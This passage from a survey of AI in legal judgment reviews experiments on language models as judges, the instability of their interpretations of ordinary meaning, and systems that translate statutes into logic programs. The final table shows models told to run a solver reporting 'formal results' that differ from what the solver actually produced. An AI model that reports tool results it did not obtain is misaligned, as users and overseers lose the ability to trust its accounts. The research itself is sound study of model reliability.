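Even perfectly stable models can disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both were very consistent, so the advice a client received depended almost entirely on which model they used.

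### The war crimes appeal

Experiments have tested how human judges decide when the law conflicts with their sympathies. Counts of invented cases and changed answers give little information about how a language model handles that conflict. Posner and Saran repeated two of the experiments with language models in place of the judges.

The first, posted in January 2025, is based on a real appeal at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether helping such an army is a crime only if the help was "specifically directed" at the atrocities. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given the case to 31 American federal judges and later to 91 law students. They varied whether the precedent in the file supported the conviction or supported reversing it, and whether the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation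 or openly mocked the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
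| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it follows the law and ignores everything else, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. Most of the difference comes from the first row, and with about eight judges per version, a few votes there matter a lot. GPT-4o also followed precedent less closely than "formalist" suggests, since it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when following the precedent meant reversing them. The students followed precedent more closely than GPT-4o did. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge who departed from it broke no rule.

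Attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges mostly failed. When Posner and Saran added to the prompt that real judges consider sympathy, its answer mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they prompted it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, now with policy arguments. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court as a legal scholar, and by their description it increased support for conviction rather than reducing it.

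Posner and Saran then tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy did affect some of the models that could take in the full documents, but not always in the same direction as it affected the judges. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the relevant details. That is hard to reconcile with their set-up, in which those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

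### The choice-of-law case

The second experiment involves a more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law does not. The accident happens in one state, both people live in the other, and the court has to choose which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow an open standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct answer under that standard. They also varied which party was more sympathetic.

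Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in 100% of its 200 runs, against 52% for 61 federal judges. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. The gap looks different once the two courts are separated:

| Court | GPT-5 correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 |
| South Dakota (open standard) | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 |

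Most of the judges had the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that it has only one right answer. The standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of injury, and some sources in the file allow a court to depart from the shared home state. A judge who chose the place of the accident may have weighed the connections differently without making a mistake. The judges did much better on the fixed rule, where the correct answer is clearer, though 13 people are too few for a reliable percentage. The judges also had 50 minutes and no clerks.

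Among other models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, and both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would have missed these errors.

### Law and justice in six experiments

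Two cases are weak evidence that language models are formalists, but *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides much broader evidence. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case.

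The humans balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the humans but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than the humans. The models' answers also varied much less than the humans' answers.

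This suggests that "formalist" may be the wrong word for the models. They follow their instructions, which in most legal experiments are to act as a judge or apply the law. In the tenancy case, a model told to apply the law might ignore how a January eviction would affect a blameless tenant, and the same model told to be fair might disregard R4. Whoever writes the prompt would settle a question that judges normally weigh case by case, which supports Linna and Linna's demand that the prompt go into the record.

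### Human-rights cases with retrieved doctrine

Engel and colleagues asked whether legal doctrine, the established tests a court has to work through, constrains a language model as it is supposed to constrain a judge. They compared the verdicts of seven models with the Court's in 13 recent Article 11 cases, counting GPT-5 as two models because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Facts only | With similar passages | With the combined outline |
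|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 38% | 46% | 85% |
| All | 73% | 80% | 96% |

Describing the Court's four stages in the prompt raised the average score by only two points, which was not statistically significant. The models needed the content of the doctrine as well as its outline. GPT-5 did worse with similar passages added than with the facts alone. However, with only 13 cases, a single case changes a score by nearly eight percentage points.

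A bigger worry is that some models may have learned the verdicts in training, since only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o finished training before the Court decided these cases. Engel and colleagues reply that models which simply remembered the results would not have improved with retrieval, but that rules out only perfect recall. GPT-5 also wrote the combined outline for every model, including the two with no knowledge of the cases. It was told to leave out any assessment of the outcome, but what it marked as decisive could still have hinted at it. The guide is a 2025 edition and might also discuss some of the cases.

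These models may also share a problem with earlier outcome classifiers, because the facts came from the Court's own short summaries. If someone wrote the summaries with the result in mind, the models had an advantage that no judge has at the start of a case.

Well-written reasons were only a weak guide to the right result. Other language models graded each answer for legal accuracy, depth, use of precedent and similar qualities. The overall grade scored 0.60 on a measure of how well it separated right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge who trusts a draft because it reads well would often be misled.

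Gemini 3 Pro's performance depended heavily on the task. It made no mistakes in the choice-of-law case when given all the sources, but a preview version agreed with the human-rights court in only 5 of 13 cases when given just the facts. Deciding whether a state was justified in restricting a protest requires weighing interests, and no single fact settles it. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

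### Fidelity to law or lack of judgment

In the judging experiments, the language models were mostly more rigid than the judges, although people usually expect learned models to be more flexible than explicit rules. This could mean that the models are more faithful to the law or that they lack something a judge needs.

There is good evidence for the first reading. Of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law in South Dakota, nine thought the parties lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made this plain mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers to the same version, and GPT-5 never made it. In the war crimes case, none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a party who lost because of it would have had nothing to appeal against. Posner and Saran also discuss a 2018 study of bail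 in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges were also considering things the law excluded.

The other reading starts from the fact that legislatures can't foresee every case, and that judges sometimes soften a rule that would produce a bad result. The damages cap may be an example. Only 31% of the judges applied it, although Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law required it in 46% of the judges' cases. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid it. The sample is too small to prove that judges dislike caps, but the suspicion is reasonable, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck such caps down. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, shortly after the experiment, holding that the cap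 violated the right to a jury trial. GPT-5 applied the cap every time Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law required it.

Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading, mainly because GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, law students would be too, which they find absurd. This argument proves less than they think, because judges also know how to run a trial and assess a witness, and neither experiment tested those skills. Students could well be better at applying a precedent to a written file and still be unfit to serve as judges.

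The judges' departures from the law were a mixture of slips, legitimate weighing and possibly a sense of justice, and the percentages don't separate these, so neither reading fits all the evidence. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes where people agree that the rules should be applied mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The arithmetic in the January case would qualify, but the hardship question would not, because the legislature called for judgment by using the word "reasonably" in R2.

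## Vague legal concepts

The hardship exception in R2 depends on the phrase "could not reasonably have avoided". Dictionary definitions of these words don't settle whether a tenant with a year's warning should have looked for work in another region. Rule-based systems handle such phrases badly because somebody has to write conditions for them in advance, while a language model will answer immediately. Vagueness is therefore a common argument for preferring statistics to rules. The strength of this argument depends on why the phrase is unclear and how good the model's answers are.

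### Open texture, ambiguity and delegation

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. He argued that a definition covers only the situations its writers had in mind. People use the word "cat" without difficulty, but nobody has decided whether an animal that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size would still be one. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about some shades, and a more precise rule could settle those disagreements. Open texture remains however precise the rule is, because a kind of case may still arise that nobody foresaw.

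H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory. In his 1958 example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly banned, and Hart called such clear cases the core of a word's meaning. Roller skates and toy cars are in the "penumbra", where the word alone does not settle whether the ban applies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart added that lawmakers' aims are incomplete too. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet decided how much quiet to give up for a child with an electric toy car, so a court has to decide when the case arises. Hart did not want lawmakers to settle all such questions in advance, because they would not know what cases would arise.

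An ambiguous phrase, unlike a vague one, has two or more separate meanings, and the reader has to pick one. In R1, for example, "at least two months in arrears" can mean that the tenant owes two months' rent or that some of the rent is two months overdue. A tenant who missed only the November payment meets the second condition in January but not the first. An encoder can program both readings and show where they give different results, but an open-textured term has no complete list of readings to program.

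Legislatures also use words such as "reasonable" or "good faith" to leave a decision to the judge. An encoder who replaces such a word with a precise definition takes that decision away from the judge. In R2, "reasonably" delegates a decision in this way, while "avoided" is open-textured, because the drafters in 2015 may never have considered a factory worker who could have taken remote work for a firm abroad.

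### Four ways to encode the phrase

The simplest treatment is to ask the user whether the tenant could reasonably have avoided the hardship. If the user is the judge, this respects the delegation of that question to the judge, and the program works out the consequences of the answer. If the user is a clerk, someone without authority decides the question, and two clerks may answer differently on identical facts. The program does not help either user understand the phrase.

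An encoder can instead write sub-rules drawn from case law. One sub-rule, based on the invented precedents Quarry and Cannery, might be that hardship was unavoidable if the tenant was not to blame for the job loss, other work was scarce and the tenant turned down no job. Tenants in similar positions then get the same answer, and the trace includes a precedent. But "scarce" is vague too, and the sub-rules cover only situations courts have already decided. If a tenant in a town with plenty of jobs spent most of the warning year in hospital, a Prolog program would find the hardship avoidable, because no sub-rule covers illness and Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. The encoder has turned a few decided examples into a complete definition, which no court intended.

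A third treatment replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, "and" normally takes the lower of two values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. With invented figures, R1 and R2 then give:

```
the arrears arose from hardship               0.9
the hardship was unavoidable                  0.6
the exception applies     min(0.9, 0.6)   =   0.6
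the landlord may end      min(1, 1 - 0.6) =   0.4
```

This suits borderline cases in one respect, because a slightly longer warning changes the result slightly instead of reversing it. But the law does not supply the 0.6. A court must also either evict or not, so it needs a cut-off, which brings back the sharp line the method was meant to avoid. The arithmetic gives "the hardship was unavoidable or it was not" a score of only 0.6, although the court must find one or the other. And a reader cannot tell whether the 0.6 reflects weak evidence, which is a matter for the burden of proof, or proven facts that only partly fit the phrase.

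In 1988 Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot proposed a treatment that keeps the disagreement visible. The encoder writes rules pointing both ways, and the program presents the arguments on each side and leaves the choice to the user. For the version of the January case in which the tenant turned down a job, the output might be:

```
Was the hardship unavoidable?
  yes   not to blame for the job loss; other work was scarce    Quarry
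  no    long warning; turned down a job                         Cannery
```

This suits a delegated decision, because the judge gets material for the judgment but still has to make it. It is of little use to someone who needs an answer and has no legal training. It can also make easy questions look hard, because one can argue both sides of almost any question.

### Telling easy questions from hard ones

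Anne Gardner's program, described in a 1987 book, was designed to separate easy legal questions from hard ones. It analysed whether an exchange of messages had created a contract. When the legal rules did not define a term further, the program looked for a tentative answer in common-sense rules about the word's normal meaning. It then compared the facts with examples from decided cases. If the examples did not contradict the tentative answer, the program treated the question as easy and accepted the answer. If the sources conflicted or there were none, it treated the question as hard and left it to a person.

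Under R2, a tenant who gambled away the rent would be an easy case, because common sense and any likely precedent support the same outcome. The tenant who turned down a job in the next town would be a hard case, because Quarry and Cannery support opposite outcomes. Unlike the two-sided display, the method gives a judge a reason to spend time on one file rather than another.

The program's weakness comes from open texture. It can judge whether a question is easy only from the facts and examples somebody has entered. If it has no way to record the tenant's hospital stay, it treats the tenant like any other who had a year to find work and didn't, and reports an easy case. It is most likely to misjudge surprising cases, which are the ones that worried Waismann and Hart.

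### Asking a language model

Unlike the four encodings, a language model is not limited to a fixed list of facts. A user can describe the hospital stay in ordinary prose and ask whether the tenant could reasonably have avoided the hardship, and the model will answer with reasons, even if no precedent mentions the facts or the question is clumsily worded.

American judges have begun to consult language models about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the dispute was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The federal appeals court decided the case on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion about the word. Dictionaries had not helped. If landscaping had to involve natural features, it would exclude walkways, and if it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard for drainage.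 Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing the trampoline qualified. ChatGPT answered yes, and Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer. Newsom argued that the models may show how people ordinarily use a word because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. The answers varied in wording, but under all of them physical restraint required some tangible force. Newsom took this agreement as a sign that the models were probably right.

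Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had argued for using language models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cites. They gave models the text of disputed contracts and asked what particular clauses meant. They argued that the method is cheap, leaves less room for a judge's preferences than choosing among dictionaries does, and is already good enough for many cases. They conceded that the final choice of meaning is a normative one that the judge must make.

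### How stable the answers are

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reran several of these experiments and found that changes that didn't affect the meaning of the words could reverse the answer. The first two rows below concern a marriage contract whose terms depended on when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later.

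| Question | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which filing counts? | A newer version of the OpenAI model | "Second", over 100 to 1 | "First", over 2 to 1 |
| Which filing counts? | The model's own phrasing, from "the … filing" to "the date of the … filing" | "First", 2 to 1 | "Second", 5 to 1 |
| Is the trampoline "landscaping"? | The preceding question, from "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" to "whats landscaping mean?" | "Yes", 2 to 1 | "No", 6 to 1 |

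OpenAI has withdrawn the model that produced the original result on the marriage contract, so nobody can repeat that test exactly. Making the question multiple choice did not help either, because most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 favoured option A whatever it contained. These are all old models, and the effects may differ in size in current ones.

In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated the trampoline question ten times with each of two models in March 2025. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5, from the family that replaced Bard, leaned towards no all ten times. Each model was consistent enough that it would have passed the test Newsom used in *Deleon*, but the two models disagreed about the insurance claim.

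*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a similar result. It tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes and phrased the final question in nine ways, such as "is John covered?", "is John not covered?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?". In only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute did the model give the same verdict under all nine phrasings. When asked the plainest question, three models each gave the same answer to every dispute, so the facts made no difference to their answers.

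The headline figure understates the consistency of GPT-4, the strongest model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict across all nine phrasings on only five of the 138 disputes, but across at least seven phrasings on 125. Some phrasings contain double negatives that people also find difficult, and nobody tested how consistently people would answer all nine. Purushothama and colleagues also chose mostly small models with little training beyond the basic stages, and took the verdict from the first word, which left no room for reasoning. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), which summarises newer results, leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones but still give some implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

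Jonathan Choi's experiment shows that the instability is concentrated in two of five contract questions from *Generative Interpretation*. Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each question and reported how widely the models' answers spread. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, used Choi's figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict would flip. They estimated that it would flip in roughly 30–50% of rewordings for those two questions, 2–9% for a third, and at most 3% for the other two.

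One could use such a spread to identify hard questions and send them to a person, as Gardner did with conflicting examples. That would be sensible, but it can miss hard questions. All ten of GPT-4's answers to the trampoline question favoured yes, so the question looked easy until a second model's answers showed that it wasn't. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases like this one, where the models are more likely to fail.

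### Accuracy against people and hidden terms

A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers need a standard to check it against, and for ordinary meaning the obvious one is a survey. Purushothama and colleagues had about 30 human judgments for each insurance dispute. The best match, GPT-4 with the plainest phrasing, agreed with the majority in 83% of disputes. The researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between yes and no. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61%. In one dispute, a policy covered water damage and a bathtub full of paint leaked through the floor. Only 17% of people thought the policy applied, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

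In an earlier study, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which objects count as vehicles under Hart's hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park. Posner and Saran describe its answers as reasonably close to people's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that three of the four ways of asking gave results significantly different from those of a survey of 2,800 people. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a judge would need to know beforehand which way of asking works.

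Arbel and Hoffman have since found a test with a definite answer. They took three real contracts, hid a clause and asked readers which of four options matched what it provided in a given dispute. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Lay people chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six language models from early 2026 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. The models scored 87% on another 119 contracts, most of them filed too recently for at least two of the models to have seen them in training.

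All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right for 87 of them. When the models failed, they tended to fail together, and a rough classification of the clauses suggests why. The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, but only 60% of the time when it did not. In the three original contracts, accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the researchers rewrote the text to favour the other party.

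This is strong evidence that current models can extract more from a contract than critics of the early experiments expected. It is weaker evidence about R2, because the model only had to recover a clause that the parties had already written. Parliament wrote no answer for the factory worker, and chose the word "reasonably" so that a court would work one out. The lower score on unusual clauses is also a concern, because a tenant in an unusual position may be the one the exception should protect.

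### Does vagueness favour statistics?

No finite set of rules settles an open-textured term, whereas a language model produces an answer for any facts. The argument for statistical AI starts from these two points, but they do not establish that a court should accept the model's answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word presupposes that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics dispute only the second assumption.

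*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example where the first assumption fails. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. Where the grading regulations gave no guidance, two examiners followed one coherent reading and the third followed another. Twenty-two of the models graded in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and none consistently sided with the third. Someone who consulted only these models would probably not have learned that a second defensible reading existed.

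"Reasonably" raises a further difficulty because whether someone acted reasonably is partly a question of what people ought to do. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of lay judgment, using models to simulate nearly 10,000 decisions. In negligence cases, the models, like lay people, gave more weight to whether others take a precaution than to its costs and benefits, the reverse of what textbooks teach. Arbel suggests that, within limits, such simulations could serve as a dictionary for judgments of reasonableness.

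The two approaches could give opposite results on R2. If most workers at the factory stayed until it closed, the tenant did what everyone else did, and the hardship looks unavoidable. But if a few weekends of job applications would have prevented an eviction, a comparison of costs and benefits suggests the tenant should have applied. A perfect record of how people use the word "reasonable" would show which view is more popular, but not which one the law should apply. Popular views of what is reasonable can be unfair or out of date.

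Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a model's persuasiveness cannot fill this gap. They discuss the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude agreed with the Court in 27, and Unikowsky often found its analysis more convincing than the Court's. He may be right, but if his opinion counts for more than the Court's, the Court's decisions can no longer be used to measure Claude's accuracy.

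Defenders of the models can fairly answer demands for perfect consistency by pointing out that judges have no formula for "reasonably" either, and that they also disagree. In the choice-of-law experiment, the judges split 22 to 26 under the open standard. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from Choi's data that on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's rating was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human rating. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9, so these models were about as close to the average as a typical person. A court could get closer by asking a hundred people, but asking one model a hundred times does not have the same effect, because it resembles questioning one person repeatedly.

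*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* takes the case for models furthest. Kieffaber imagines a new country that replaces its judges with a single model, which tells citizens in advance how it would rule. He argues that anyone who wants judges to follow the text for the sake of predictability should welcome this. A tenant would benefit from knowing what R2 required before the factory closed. But the thought experiment assumes that the model interprets words with perfect accuracy, and it is unclear what perfect accuracy would mean for "reasonably". Models were also rigid in experiments where they judged cases, which gives some reason to doubt that they would weigh a tenant's circumstances as the word requires.

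Disagreements between judges have different consequences from disagreements between models. If two judges read R2 differently, each has to give reasons that the losing party can attack, and a higher court can choose between the readings and bind later courts. When GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 disagreed about the trampoline, neither model had authority over the other, and a judge who had consulted both would still have had to decide what "landscaping" meant. A judge may adopt a model's view, as with a point from a lawyer's argument, but the judge's reasons have to support it.

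## Systems in which a language model translates law into logic

In autoformalisation, a language model writes formal statements and a solver works out what follows from them. This is meant to give a judge something easier to check than a language model's answer about R2. It would also save much of the expert time needed to encode a statute by hand.

The model can translate the statute, the facts of the case or both. The solver is often Prolog or a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether a set of statements about logic and numbers can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows, the program adds the opposite of the conclusion to the other statements. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. If the program crashes, runs too long or returns something that is not an answer, researchers usually count this as a refusal, and the case goes to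 a person.

### A proof from a wrong translation

Suppose the January tenant's rent is €800 a month, so seven months' arrears come to €5,600. A language model translates R1 and then, separately, the landlord's accounts:

```
R1       the landlord may end the lease
           if   arrears >= 2

Fact     arrears = 5600

Result   the landlord may end the lease         proven
```

The debt is in months of rent in the rule but in euros in the fact. Each line is a reasonable translation of its source, the program runs without an error, and the result is correct as far as R1 goes, so testing the program on the January case would not reveal the mistake. But for a tenant who owes €400, half a month's rent, the program compares 400 with 2 and again "proves" that the landlord may end the lease. The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the formal statements.

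### One hundred tax cases

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) measured how often such programs get the right answer on 100 invented cases from SARA, a benchmark based on nine sections of the US tax code. SARA's makers had edited the sections to remove ambiguities and translated both the sections and all the cases into Prolog by hand. An answer counted as right only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar.

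The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model read the law and the facts and answered directly. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, which had ten seconds to produce an answer. In the third, experts had already encoded the statutes and the model translated only the facts, with the five most similar cases and their expert translations included in the prompt. Each cell in the table shows how many cases were right, wrong and unanswered.

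| Model | Direct answer | Model writes the whole program | Expert-written statutes and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

Only o3 got more cases right by writing its own program than by answering directly. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes that way but also lost 23 correct answers. GPT-4.1 was much weaker than GPT-5 without the expert material but did as well with it. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, did far worse than DeepSeek-V3, which is not. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may get in the way when a model has to copy the format of worked examples.

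The good results in the last column depend on statutes that experts had already encoded and 99 other cases that they had solved under those statutes. A court applying a new Act would have no encoded statute or solved cases to use.

### What a refusal is worth

A simple count of correct answers treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. Jurayj and colleagues instead estimated what each would cost a company that filed people's taxes and paid for its own errors:

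```
tax overpaid                                  the whole overpayment
tax underpaid by more than $5,000
  and by more than 10% of the tax owed        20% of the shortfall
tax underpaid by less than that               $0
no answer                                     $270
```

The 20% is a penalty in American tax law, and $270 is the tax authority's estimate of what an average person spends on filing. The average over all 100 cases is the break-even price. This is the least the company could charge per customer without losing money.

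A system that refused every case would have a break-even price of $270. GPT-5 answering directly had a break-even price of $299, so by this measure it was worse than refusing every case, even though it got 76 cases right. Writing its own programs lowered the price to $123, and the expert material lowered it to $16. For o3, writing programs cut the price from $6,432 to $47. A few very large errors account for much of the cost, so some of these estimates are rough, and the $299 figure has a margin of error of $288.

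The refusals are less selective than these prices suggest. A program usually fails to run because of a coding mistake, which has little to do with whether the legal answer is doubtful. When GPT-5 wrote its own programs, it answered 66 cases and got 80% of those right, barely more than the 76% it got by answering directly. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 for a direct answer twice and accepted it only if the two answers matched, was more selective, with 73 right, 9 wrong and 18 unanswered. Its break-even price was still $219 because the remaining errors were expensive.

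The strictest combination accepted GPT-4.1's direct answer only if it matched the result of a program that used the expert-written statutes. It made no mistakes but left 53 of the 100 cases unanswered.

These prices do not apply in court. When the program refuses to answer, the case goes back to the judge, who would have had to decide it anyway. A tenant who wrongly loses a home suffers a harm that the tax formula does not measure. Refusing is therefore more attractive in court than in tax filing, as long as the judge does not assume that every case the program answers is easy.

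### Newer models and altered rules

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, again using the expert-written statutes. GPT-4o computed the right tax in 10% of cases directly and in 82% with Prolog. Prolog helped stronger models much less, raising GPT-5.1 from 82% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 88%. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, direct answers were more accurate, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 95% directly and 87% with Prolog.

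Some of the direct scores may reflect memorisation, because SARA has been public since 2020. The researchers tested for this by asking each model to pick out the original text of a case from among reworded versions, since a model that can do so may also have memorised the answer. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

The researchers then changed numbers in both the rules and the cases. The first two rows below are for yes-or-no questions that involve amounts, and the last two are for computing the tax.

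| Task and model | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, GPT-5 | 98% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| Yes or no, Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Tax owed, GPT-5 | 80% | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| Tax owed, Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 73% | 88% | 81% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that a language model translates more reliably than it reasons. The yes-or-no results support this, but memory may not explain the whole drop on the altered questions, because the false statements in them were wrong by only 1–5% and so were hard to spot without an exact calculation.

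Other results are difficult to compare with these. SOLAR, the system in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025), divides the translation among several AI agents. With o4-mini it scored 87.5% on SARA's tax calculations, but any amount within 10% of the correct tax counted as right.

People had still encoded the law in these newer tests, but in *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) models wrote both the law and the facts in Prolog, for cases selected because they were hard. The team included all three researchers from the earlier tax experiment. No method was consistently best. On 35 tax cases, GPT-5.1 improved from 16% to 44% when it wrote programs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41% to 22%. On immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 did better when it answered directly. With so few cases, the margins of error are often 15 percentage points or more in each direction.

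The benchmark also includes questions about American state housing law, the field closest to the tenancy case. On the hard questions, GPT-5.1 scored 18 out of 100 when answering directly and 41 with a program, which is still below what guessing would normally achieve. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. Many of the faulty programs ran without crashing, so treating crashes as refusals would not have caught them.

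### Assumptions nobody wrote down

SARA's makers removed the ambiguities from its statutes, but real legal texts leave much unstated. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each clause was paired with a statement, and the task was to say whether the clause proves the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

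The researchers took 400 examples from an existing dataset, which answered such questions as a lawyer would, and relabelled them by strict logic. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "open". For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A lawyer would conclude that this may include spoken information, but in strict logic that follows only if someone adds the premise that speaking is a way of disclosing. Even with written guidelines, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples.

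The test had 610 examples, including added variants. The table compares three methods. In the second, the model translated the text into logic and was told to run the solver and report the result. In the third, the researchers ran the solver themselves.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reports a formal result | Solver's actual result | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
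| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

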